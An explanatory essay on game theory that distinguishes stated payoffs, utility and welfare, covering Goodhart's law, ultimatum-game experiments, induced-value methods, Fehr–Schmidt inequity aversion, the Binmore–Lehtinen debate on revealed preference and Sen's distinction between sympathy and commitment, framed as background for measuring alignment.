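# Payoffs, utility and welfare: how proxy numbers fail and what this means for measuring alignment

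## What do the numbers in a payoff table mean?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as her own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. A game theorist writes down a number for each player at each possible result, then works out what a player who wants a high number would do. Economists who evaluate policies do much the same with incomes, and engineers who train AI systems do so with scores or rewards. All of them need the number to stand for something that somebody wants, or that makes somebody's life go better, and often it does not. The same problem affects *alignment*, the degree to which one agent's preferences or actions serve another's interests,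 because anyone who wants to measure it must first put numbers on those interests.

Suppose Ann and Bob each privately choose to cooperate or defect. An experimenter then pays them in dollars according to the table below, where Ann's payment comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a robber who confesses alone goes free while her partner serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves two. Confessing corresponds to defecting in Ann and Bob's game.

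### Strategies and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for the game. In chess, a strategy includes a move for every position that might come up. Ann and Bob each choose once between two moves, without seeing the other's choice, so each has only two strategies. Each pair of strategies, one for each player, produces an *outcome*, so the table has four outcomes.

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any of her other strategies, given what the other player does. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is her only best response in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob.

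A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only her own. Either player gains 2 by switching to defection from 3, 3. Ann gains 1 by switching from 0, 5, and Bob gains 1 by switching from 5, 0. Whoever switches from 1, 1 loses 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would get more at 3, 3. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because if Ann believed that Bob would keep his word, she could break hers and get 5.

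Some games have more than one equilibrium, and others have none unless the players randomise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* begins with two hunters who can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With payoffs of 2 each for the deer, 1 for a hare and 0 for hunting deer alone, "both hunt deer" and "both hunt hare" are both equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium is for both players to randomise, each showing heads half the time. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium once players may randomise. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and the definition doesn't single one out when there are several.

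The experimenter can turn the dilemma into either of the two extreme types of game by changing the rule. Under one new rule, each player receives their own entry in the first table minus the other player's, and pays the difference if it is negative. Under the other, Ann and Bob pool their winnings and split them equally.

| Outcome | Original payments | Lead over the other | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
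| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Only Bob defects | 0, 5 | −5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Ann defects | 5, 0 | 5, −5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Paying each player for their lead over the other creates a *constant-sum game*, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. Here the total is zero, so the game is also called "zero-sum". Defecting still dominates, but it no longer lowers the players' combined payoff, which is fixed. Splitting the total equally creates a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Ann now gets 3 rather than 2.5 by cooperating if Bob cooperates, and 2.5 rather than 1 if he defects. Cooperating therefore dominates, so there is no longer a dilemma.

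The original game lies between these extremes. Its totals are 6, 5, 5 and 2, so the players have something to win together and something to fight over. Each original payment is the equal split plus half the lead, so Ann's 5 is 2.5 + 2.5 and her 0 is 2.5 − 2.5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of the games theorists now study mix the two in this way. The deer hunt is also a mixture, though its conflict is mild. A hunter whose partner deserts her gets 0 while the deserter gets 1.

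### Dollars, preferences and lives

The numbers so far have been dollars. The argument for defection also assumed that all Ann cares about in the outcome is getting as many dollars as possible for herself, which no table of dollars can show. Without that assumption, the 5 in her cell could stand for three different things.

A number in a payoff table may be a *stated payoff*, a *utility* or a level of *welfare*. A stated payoff is the number somebody wrote into the table or set as an objective, such as five dollars, five points or a score of five. A utility represents an agent's preferences, all things considered, including her preferences over gambles. A level of welfare measures how well her life goes for her.

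Game theorists officially use the numbers to mean utility, which represents how the players evaluate each outcome, whether that outcome is money, winning or feeling guilty. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's *Philosophy of Game Theory*, one of the field's most important methodological principles is that payoffs include every consideration that may affect a player's choice. If Ann cares about what happens to Bob, her payoffs must already reflect it. An experimenter can therefore set up a Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars, but whether Ann and Bob are in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on their preferences. The players also don't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two saints, each of whom wants only to feed the hungry children of her own city.

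The word "utility" has changed its meaning, which accounts for a good deal of the confusion. Economists and philosophers influenced by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used it to mean an amount of psychological fulfilment, something close to welfare. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined it in terms of choice, and by the 1950s his usage was standard. In his sense, an agent's utility is whatever her behaviour suggests she consistently acts to make more probable. This makes "agents maximise their utility" true by definition. Many theorists welcome that because they want the theory to cover bees, firms and countries as well as people. But the older sense persists. The encyclopedia entry that reports Samuelson's redefinition introduces utility, earlier in the same paragraph, as a ranking of "subjective welfare".

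The two senses are easy to tell apart in the case of a firm. A firm that chooses consistently has a utility function in Samuelson's sense, but few would say that it has a life that can go well or badly for it.

### Utility from gambles

Only the order of the numbers matters in Ann and Bob's table. If we replace Ann's 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 100, 3, 2 and 1, defecting is still her best response to whatever Bob does. Theorists call a utility function *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers has meaning. In the Stanford entry's example, 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking of three goods exactly as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do.

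The order of the numbers is no longer enough when outcomes depend on chance, as they do whenever players randomise. Suppose Ann can choose between mutual cooperation for certain and a coin toss between her best and worst outcomes. If her payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the toss averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation, so she should decline it. If they are 100, 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 50.5 and she should accept it. Both sets of numbers rank the four outcomes identically, so we need to know something about Ann's attitude to gambles to tell which set describes her.

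Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this the basis of measurement. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. For example, if someone is indifferent between 40 dollars for sure and an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars, her utility for 40 dollars is 0.5 on a scale where 0 dollars has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1. The gamble pays 50 dollars on average, so she is willing to give up an average of 10 dollars to avoid the risk. Someone who cared only about the average would have a utility of 0.4 for 40 dollars.

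The numbers are useful because they predict further choices. Suppose she is also indifferent between 20 dollars and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of 100 and a 0.7 chance of nothing, which gives 20 dollars a utility of 0.3. She then has to choose between 20 dollars and an even chance of 40 or nothing. Both are worth 20 dollars on average, but the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. This is below 0.3, so she will take the 20 dollars.

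This method works only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must not be circular. Where the method requires a probability that makes her indifferent, such a probability must exist. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when the same chance of a third prize is mixed into both. Real people sometimes violate this last condition, and when they do, no utility function of this kind describes their preferences exactly.

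Even for a perfectly orderly person, the numbers are not unique. If *u* represents her preferences, so does

*v* = *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

Mathematicians call this a *positive affine transformation*. It doesn't change her choices, because the expected value of *v* for any gamble is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, so all gambles stay in the same order. With *a* = 200 and *b* = −50, the utilities of 0, 40 and 100 dollars become −50, 50 and 150. The even gamble between 0 and 100 dollars has an expected utility of 50, which is still the utility of the sure 40 dollars. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.25 and 1. The three sums stay in the same order, but the gamble now has an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure 40 dollars has a utility of only 0.25, so the numbers no longer reflect the indifference that the measurement started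 from.

Only positive affine transformations of the indifference probabilities will work as utilities. If we give the worst outcome an arbitrary number *c* and the best a larger number *d*, an outcome with indifference probability *p* must receive *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *p*, which is a positive affine transformation of *p*. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the person's choices determine everything else. A different zero would change the ratio between two utilities, so it is meaningless to say that 100 dollars has twice the utility of 40 dollars. Equal differences stay equal on every permissible scale, so we can meaningfully say that, for this person, going from 0 to 40 dollars adds as much utility as going from 40 to 100.

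Each person's utility scale is based only on that person's own judgements about which outcomes are best and worst and which options they are indifferent between, and Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen conclude that comparing such utilities between persons is meaningless. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, his best responses or the equilibrium. Adding his utilities to Ann's therefore requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare.

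This complicates the idea of a constant-sum game. If Bob's numbers in the "lead over the other" column are utilities, multiplying them by ten leaves the players just as opposed as before, but the cells no longer add up to zero. A constant total in dollars is a fact about the money, but a game with utility payoffs should count as constant-sum if *some* permissible rescaling makes the total constant. Similarly, it should count as a common-payoff game if some permissible rescaling makes the players' payoffs equal in every cell.

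### Goodhart's law

Measuring utilities with gambles is laborious, and nobody can measure welfare directly. People who have to judge or steer an outcome therefore tend to use something they can count, such as income, exam marks or points in a game. A stand-in like this is called a *proxy*, and the quantity people want it to track is the *true objective*. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true objective once people use it as a target.

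Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. It holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Goodhart almost certainly also wrote *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person recollection on a blog about central banking. According to this account, central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country naturally chose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck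 that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart made the remark at a conference in Sydney as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and was surprised by the attention it later received. In retrospect, he explains that when the authorities change how they exercise control, the people they control have a reason to change their behaviour. The authorities may also adjust their own conduct, or overlook manipulation, in order to claim success.

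The version of the law that most people now quote came from outside economics. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded Hoskin's version into the one now commonly quoted in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about auditing British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more they all expect to get one.

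Goodhart's claim was about one kind of statistical relationship under one kind of pressure, whereas Strathern's covers any measure. No new proof supports the broader version. The law is still a generalisation from experience, so the "tend to" in Goodhart's original wording is an accurate qualification. The law also combines several mechanisms, of which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four.

### Two gaps

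Ann's dollar payoffs are a proxy that can fail in two ways. They may not match her utility, because she may prefer the 3 dollars from mutual cooperation to the 5 she could get by cheating Bob. Her utility may also differ from her welfare. She may prefer the 5, all things considered, but because she is mistaken about what it will do for her, or for the sake of something that doesn't affect how her own life goes.

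The two gaps differ in how easily an observer can detect them. An experimenter who treats dollars as utilities will predict that Ann defects, and if she cooperates, he has reason to doubt that assumption. If he treats her utilities as her welfare, her choices may never contradict him, because the utilities already fit everything she does. Someone acting on Ann's behalf could make either mistake, by earning her money in a way she would have refused or by giving her what she asked for when it harms her.

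## Why do stated payoffs differ from what players want?

Much of the evidence that players want something besides their own money comes from the *ultimatum game*. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) made the game famous.

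Suppose both players want only money for themselves. The responder then does better by accepting any positive amount than by refusing it, so a proposer who realises this offers her the smallest coin, or nothing. This is the game's *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies remain best responses from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Without that extra condition, the theory predicts very little, because a Nash equilibrium can support any split, as Cox and Sadiraj (2018) point out in *Incentives*. For example, if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below half, the proposer's best response is to offer half, and the responder never has to carry out her threat. Subgame perfection excludes this threat because a responder who wanted only money would accept a low offer once it was made.

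People don't play this way. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report the 1982 experiment, in which players divided 4 or 10 German marks. In 21 games between inexperienced players, the average offer was 37% and the most common was an equal split, which seven proposers chose. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. But responders refused five of the 21 offers, giving up money each time.

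These were small samples and small sums, but the pattern has held up. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. When there was more money to divide, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often. Experimenters have also varied the country, the degree of anonymity and the players' experience. Some of these changes affect the results, but according to *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (Samuelson, 2004), no combination produces the predicted outcome reliably enough to explain away the results that contradict it.

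In the ultimatum game, refusals are better evidence than offers that players want something besides money. A proposer who offers 40% may be fair-minded, or he may be selfish and expect the responder to refuse a lower offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and related games, reports that most responders turn down offers of 20% or below, so the second explanation is quite plausible. A responder has no later move to worry about, so if she understands the game and still refuses, she must value something more than the money.

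### What does a refusal refute?

Experimenters at first took such results as evidence against subgame perfection. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that this was premature, because the prediction rests on several hypotheses at once. He used a miniature version of the game in which the proposer has only two options. He can split the money 50/50, which the responder cannot refuse, or propose 90/10, which she can. To predict that he will propose 90/10 and that she will accept, we have to assume all of the following:

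1. The responder prefers 10% to nothing for either player.
2. She acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or is confident enough of them.
4. He prefers 90% to an equal split.
5. He acts on his preferences and what he knows.

If he chooses the equal split, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from his choice. The first is the obvious one to doubt, and it concerns what the responder wants rather than the equilibrium concept.

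The game in Weibull's example can be played in three ways: an equal split, an accepted 90/10 split or a refused one. Leaving out ties, each player can rank these in six ways, so the same rules and payments are compatible with 36 different games. Suppose the responder would rather refuse 10% than take it, and the proposer likes 90% best and nothing least. A proposer who knows the responder's preferences will then choose the equal split, as subgame perfection requires. The equal split would therefore support the theory in this case, although experimenters had treated it as evidence against the theory.

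Weibull therefore distinguishes a *game protocol*, the rules and material consequences, from a *game*, which also includes the players' preferences. These preferences may depend on more than the final payments. Weibull cites experiments in which responders' refusals depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Someone who resents a 90/10 split when the alternative was 50/50 may not resent it when the alternative was 100/0, although she receives 10% in both cases. Weibull also describes a person who refuses money because it was stolen.

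If we can blame every failed prediction on wrong assumptions about players' preferences, no experiment will ever count against the theory. Weibull's remedy is to find out more about those preferences. Predictions can also fail for other reasons. He notes that the assumption of rationality is plainly false in chess, where no human knows the best move from every position. The joint-hypothesis argument shows only that testing an equilibrium concept requires independent grounds for the other assumptions.

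### Can an experimenter fix preferences with money?

An experimenter can get such grounds by creating the players' preferences. The economist Vernon Smith set out this method, called *induced value*, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter sets a price for something worthless, such as a token, and promises to buy it back at that price, so people who want money will want tokens.

Suppose he will pay a subject 5 dollars for her first token, 3 for her second and 1 for her third, and she can buy tokens in a market for 2 dollars each. She gains 3 dollars on the first and 1 on the second, and would lose 1 on the third, so she buys two. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much she likes money, or how her liking for it changes as she gets more. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, shows this in general. Let *R*(*q*) be the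 amount the experimenter pays for *q* tokens, *p* the market price and *U* her utility for money. She chooses *q* to maximise *U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*), which requires

(*R*′(*q*) − *p*) × *U*′ = 0.

She always prefers more money, so *U*′ is positive and we can divide by it. That leaves *R*′(*q*) = *p*, so she buys until the next token is worth what it costs. Her utility function no longer appears, and her demand depends only on numbers the experimenter wrote down.

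The method works well in markets. Experimenters who induce values for buyers and costs for sellers can calculate the largest total gain possible from trade and compare it with the gain traders achieve. Cox and Sadiraj report that traders in double auctions, where both sides call out prices, get close to 100% of the possible gain within a few rounds.

All this assumes that a person will choose the option with more money if choosing takes no effort, the options are otherwise identical, and she is "autonomous", meaning that she attends only to her own reward. Smith explained how these conditions can fail. Thinking and trading take effort, and a subject may not bother to look for a gain of a few cents. Experimenters therefore make the rewards large compared with the effort, or pay a small commission on each trade. Subjects may also enjoy winning for its own sake. This does no harm if enjoyment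 rises with profit, because both motives then favor the same choices. The payment must also depend on what the subject does, because a fixed fee for turning up gives her no reason to choose one action over another.

A subject may also misunderstand the game. Cox and Sadiraj point out that a higher payment can make a lazy subject try harder but may do nothing for one who wrongly believes she understands the game, because she needs practice.

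The hardest problem is a subject who cares what the others get. The usual remedy is to tell each player only her own payoffs, so that she can't compare them with anyone else's. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel tested this in the early 1960s with games between two competing sellers. As Cox and Sadiraj describe it, sellers who didn't know each other's profits behaved much as the theory of profit-maximising sellers predicts. When they did know, their behaviour varied more widely, and Fouraker and Siegel identified three aims among them. Some sellers tried to maximise their own profit, some their own profit minus the other's, and some the sum of the two. To check that these aims explained the variation, the researchers ran further sessions with bonuses. Bonuses for pairs with a high combined profit produced cooperation, and bonuses for whichever seller earned more produced rivalry.

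Keeping payoffs private helps little in the Ann and Bob example or the ultimatum game, because a player usually has to know the other's payoffs to predict what the other will do. Anyone who knows those payoffs can also be envious, generous or indignant about them. Larger payments may weaken such motives without removing them. Cox and Sadiraj cite a 2011 experiment in which very large sums made responders less likely to refuse, which suggests that responders weigh their objections against the money and that the objections prevail when the sum is small.

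### Asking the players

In *Monetary payoffs and utility in laboratory experiments*, Veszteg and Funaki (2018) had subjects repeatedly play simple two-person games for money, including Prisoner's Dilemmas. They also asked each subject what she expected the other player to do and how satisfied she would be with each possible outcome. They could then replace the money payoffs with the satisfaction ratings to see which game the subject thought she was playing.

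The game implied by subjects' ratings differed from the intended one in 40 to 80% of cases. Most subjects (57%) tried to maximise their earnings and tended to see the game as intended, but 27% consistently interpreted it in an unexpected way and therefore acted unexpectedly. Repetition and experience reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

A satisfaction rating is not quite a utility in the modern sense, which describes what people choose rather than what they say. A subject might knowingly choose an outcome that she would find less satisfying. However, only the order of the outcomes matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and ratings can provide that order. The questions may also have affected how subjects played. Cox and Sadiraj mention evidence that asking people to predict others' choices moves their own choices closer to the theoretical prediction. If that happened here, the experiment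 may understate how far people ordinarily depart from the choices that would earn them the most money.

### A formula for envy and guilt

To make predictions about players who care about each other's money, we need to write down how they care. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula in 1999. If a player receives *x* and the other receives *y*, her utility is

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

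The first term is her own money. The second lowers her utility when she has less than the other player, and the third lowers it when she has more. *α* is her envy weight and *β* is her guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least zero, less than 1 and no greater than *α*, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. If both weights are zero, she cares only about her own money.

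Suppose the players in an ultimatum game have 10 dollars to divide, and the proposer offers the responder *s* dollars, which is less than half. If she accepts, she gets 10 − 2*s* dollars less than the proposer, so her utility is *s* − *α*(10 − 2*s*), where *α* is the weight she gives to envy. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. When *α* is 1, her utility from accepting is 3*s* − 10, which is negative if *s* is below about 3.33. She therefore refuses an offer of 3 dollars, which would give her a utility of −1, and accepts an offer of 4 dollars, which gives her a utility of 2.

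If the envy weight is *α*, the lowest offer a responder will accept is 10*α*/(1 + 2*α*). This rises from 0 towards 5 as *α* increases from 0, so envy alone never leads anyone to refuse an equal split. In Weibull's miniature game, where the low offer would be 1 dollar out of 10, a weight of just over 1/8 is enough to make the responder refuse it.

The formula also shows that offers reveal little about a proposer's guilt. When he offers less than half, his utility is (10 − *s*) − *β*(10 − 2*s*), which falls as *s* rises if *β* is below 1/2. If *β* is above 1/2, he offers half regardless of the responder's envy. A proposer who feels no guilt but knows the responder's envy weight will make the smallest offer the responder will accept, which is 3.33 if the weight is 1 and 4 if it is 2. Selfish proposers facing envious responders could therefore produce the average offer in the meta-analysis.

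Samuelson defends such models against the complaint that they are too simple. He argues that vague appeals to fairness can accommodate almost any result, while a formula makes clear predictions that new games could prove wrong. The formula here has a known flaw because it includes only the final payments, but the experiments Weibull cites indicate that responders also care about which alternatives were available.

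### Given and effective payoffs

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut described the same step more generally in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). They distinguished the *given matrix*, a payoff table that reflects only each person's immediate self-interest, from the *effective matrix*, the table that guides behaviour. People transform the first into the second by taking other things into account, such as the partner's results, their future together or a rule of conduct. Fouraker and Siegel's sellers illustrate two such transformations, adding the other's profit to one's own or subtracting it.

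Suppose the given matrix lists Ann's and Bob's payoffs in dollars, and Bob values each outcome at his own dollars plus 0.8 times Ann's. The last column shows the same calculation with any weight *w* in place of 0.8.

| Outcome | Dollars (Ann, Bob) | Bob's effective payoff, weight 0.8 | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 | 3 + 3*w* |
| Only Bob defects | 0, 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 |
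| Only Ann defects | 5, 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5*w* |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + *w* |

If Ann cooperates, Bob gets a utility of 5.4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 4 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting. Cooperating is now his dominant choice. If Ann cares only about her own money, defecting is still her dominant choice, so in the only equilibrium she defects and gets 5 dollars, while he cooperates and gets nothing. Bob's utility of 4 is higher than the 1.8 he would have got by defecting, although anyone who looked only at the dollars would think he had made a mistake.

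Whether Bob cooperates depends on *w*, the weight he gives to Ann's payoff. If Ann cooperates, cooperating costs him 2 dollars and brings her 3, so it is worthwhile if 3*w* > 2, or *w* > 2/3. If she defects, cooperating costs him 1 dollar and brings her 4, so *w* need only exceed 1/4. Bob therefore always defects if *w* is below 1/4 and always cooperates if it is above 2/3. In between, he cooperates only if he expects Ann to defect. With a weight of 0.5, for example, his payoff is 4.5 if both cooperate, 5 if only he defects, 2.5 if only he cooperates and 1.5 if both defect. If Ann has the same weight, there are two equilibria without randomising, each with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

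This moderately kind Bob cooperates when Ann defects and defects when she cooperates because he cares about total payoffs, not fairness, and each dollar he gives up does Ann more good when she defects. A Bob with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences does the reverse if his guilt weight *β* exceeds 2/5. If Ann cooperates, he gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5*β* by defecting, so he cooperates. If she defects, he gets −5*α* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he defects. If both players have such preferences, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in the deer hunt.

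We could tell these two Bobs apart by letting Ann move first and showing Bob her move. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) uses eight such sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payments to study how the temptation to defect affects people's willingness to return cooperation.

Bob might also care about Ann's utility rather than her dollars, while she cares about his. This looks circular, but in simple cases it does no damage. Let *m* stand for money, *w* for Bob's weight on Ann's utility and *v* for her weight on his, so that *U*(Bob) = *m*(Bob) + *w* × *U*(Ann) and *U*(Ann) = *m*(Ann) + *v* × *U*(Bob). Substituting the second equation into the first gives

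*U*(Bob) = (*m*(Bob) + *w* × *m*(Ann)) / (1 − *wv*).

As long as *wv* is less than 1, this only divides Bob's earlier payoffs by a positive constant, so his preferences and the thresholds don't change.

### Can anyone act against their payoffs?

One view of effective payoffs is that whatever Bob does must be what they favour. The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended a view of this kind for many years. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes him at length and argues against him, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

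On Binmore's account, we set Bob's payoffs by first asking what he would do if he knew that Ann had cooperated. If he would defect, we write a larger number for defecting than for cooperating in that case. Then we ask what he would do if he knew that she had defected, and fill in the other two numbers in the same way. If he would defect in both cases, what he knows about her choice makes no difference, so he will also defect when he doesn't know it. Binmore concludes that "a consistent player must choose a strongly dominant strategy". He thinks it is a mistake to say that Bob defects *because* his payoff is higher, since we made it higher because he would defect. If Bob cooperates, we have written down the wrong payoffs.

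Defining payoffs by players' choices is an attractive way to enforce the principle that payoffs include every motive. Binmore would include sympathy and even what Amartya Sen calls commitment. Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include all motives and that we should expect players in a real Prisoner's Dilemma to defect, but he denies that choices in a game can *define* the payoffs of that game.

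One of his examples shows how misleading such choices can be. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then chooses how the game ends. If he goes left, she chooses between payoffs of (2, 4) and (0, 3), with player 1's payoff first. If he goes right, she chooses between (3, 2) and (0, 3). She would choose (2, 4) on the left and (0, 3) on the right, so player 1 goes left and gets 2. He would rather have the outcome worth 3, but going right would have given him 0. A theorist who inferred his preferences from his choice would wrongly conclude that he prefers the outcome worth 2 to the one worth 3.

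In Hausman's example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses him. He surely prefers being accepted, but no choice of his could reveal this, because Elizabeth chooses between those two outcomes. The same problem arises in any game, because some outcomes differ only in what another player does.

Binmore can reply that his questions are hypothetical and concern what Bob *would* do if he knew Ann's move. Lehtinen accepts hypothetical payoffs, but points out that the theory then loses its supposed advantage. Defining preferences by choices was appealing because we can observe choices, but we can't observe a choice that Bob never faces.

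The Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma only because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Even complete answers to Binmore's questions would not show whether Bob has this preference, and neither would any other choice he makes within the game. Suppose Bob's original payoffs rise by $10 in both outcomes where Ann defects. He now gets $10 instead of $0 when only she defects, and $11 instead of $1 when both do. He still gains $2 by defecting if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, so he would answer both questions as before. But he now prefers mutual defection, which pays him $11, to mutual cooperation, which pays him $3.

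Binmore's approach, like Weibull's argument, risks making subgame perfection untestable. If we assign a higher payoff to refusing whenever a responder refuses, no result could count against it. Lehtinen quotes Binmore as conceding that a strict revealed-preference approach would make *backward induction*, or reasoning from the last move to the first, true by definition. For the same reason, if we measure preferences by assuming that people play an equilibrium, we cannot use the same results to test whether they play it.

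If payoffs are to explain a choice, we need to know them from evidence other than that choice. The critics' position depends on this being possible, and an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, which Samuelson describes, shows that it is. Subjects divided money between themselves and a recipient who had no say, and the experimenters varied how much the recipient gained for each dollar the subject gave up. Many subjects cared about more than their own money, yet most chose consistently enough for a stable set of preferences to describe their choices. This vindicates part of Binmore's view, because choices did reveal preferences. But since those choices were made in a different task from the one to be explained, they could help predict what subjects would do in it.

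We could test Bob by offering him the chance to give up a dollar so that Ann gets a larger amount. If he accepts when she would get $1.50, his weight on Ann's payoff is at least 2/3, and we should expect him to cooperate in the original game whatever he thinks she will do. If he refuses even when she would get $4, his weight is at most 1/4, and we should expect him to defect.

Bob's choice in the first task may not predict his choice in the second. Binmore doubts that preferences fitted to one game will predict how people play another, or even how the same people play once they have more experience. He notes that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and that their behaviour changes a lot as they learn. Bob may also feel differently about giving money to Ann when she has no say than when she is free to cheat him. If he gives generously in the first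 task and then defects in the second, we will have to find out whether he misunderstood the game, failed to act on his preferences, or cares about something that a weight on Ann's dollars leaves out.

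## Do a player's utilities measure the player's welfare?

Suppose an experimenter correctly measures Bob's preferences and finds that he gives Ann's money a weight of 0.8. Bob's utility is then 4 when he cooperates and she defects, and 1.8 when both defect. He prefers the outcome in which Ann exploits him, even though he goes home with nothing instead of a dollar. Whether he is better off in that outcome depends on why he gives weight to her money.

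### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) distinguished two reasons for acting on someone else's behalf. A person acts from *sympathy* if she acts because the other's fortunes affect her own welfare. She acts from *commitment* if she acts for some reason other than her own welfare, typically by choosing an option she believes is worse for her than an available alternative. If hearing about torture makes her ill, her concern is sympathy, but if it leaves her no worse off and she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, it is commitment.

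Bob's weight of 0.8 could come from sympathy or commitment. A sympathetic Bob is pleased for Ann, and each dollar she gets does him as much good as 80 cents of his own, so his utility of 4 when she exploits him describes his welfare fairly. A committed Bob thinks he ought to take her money into account but gets nothing out of her having it. If only his own money affects how his life goes, his welfare is 0 when she exploits him and 1 when both defect, so he makes himself worse off by cooperating. The two Bobs have the same utilities and cooperate in the same games, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart.

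Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when the second takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. This reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness, and would have preferred to eat the large one.

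When economists infer, as they often do, that the thing Ann chose must be better for her than another she could have had, they assume she was choosing what she thought best for herself. That assumption is false if she acted out of commitment. If she kept a promise out of duty, for example, she may have gained by it, but she would have kept it even if she hadn't, so her choice is not evidence that she gained.

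We can make the inference hold by definition if we infer a person's utility from her choices and call that utility her interest. Anyone who chooses consistently then pursues her own interest, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant", as Sen puts it. The theologian Joseph Butler argued against this move in the 1720s. Sen objects that it assumes too little, because it ignores every source of information about preferences and welfare apart from choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare is only one.

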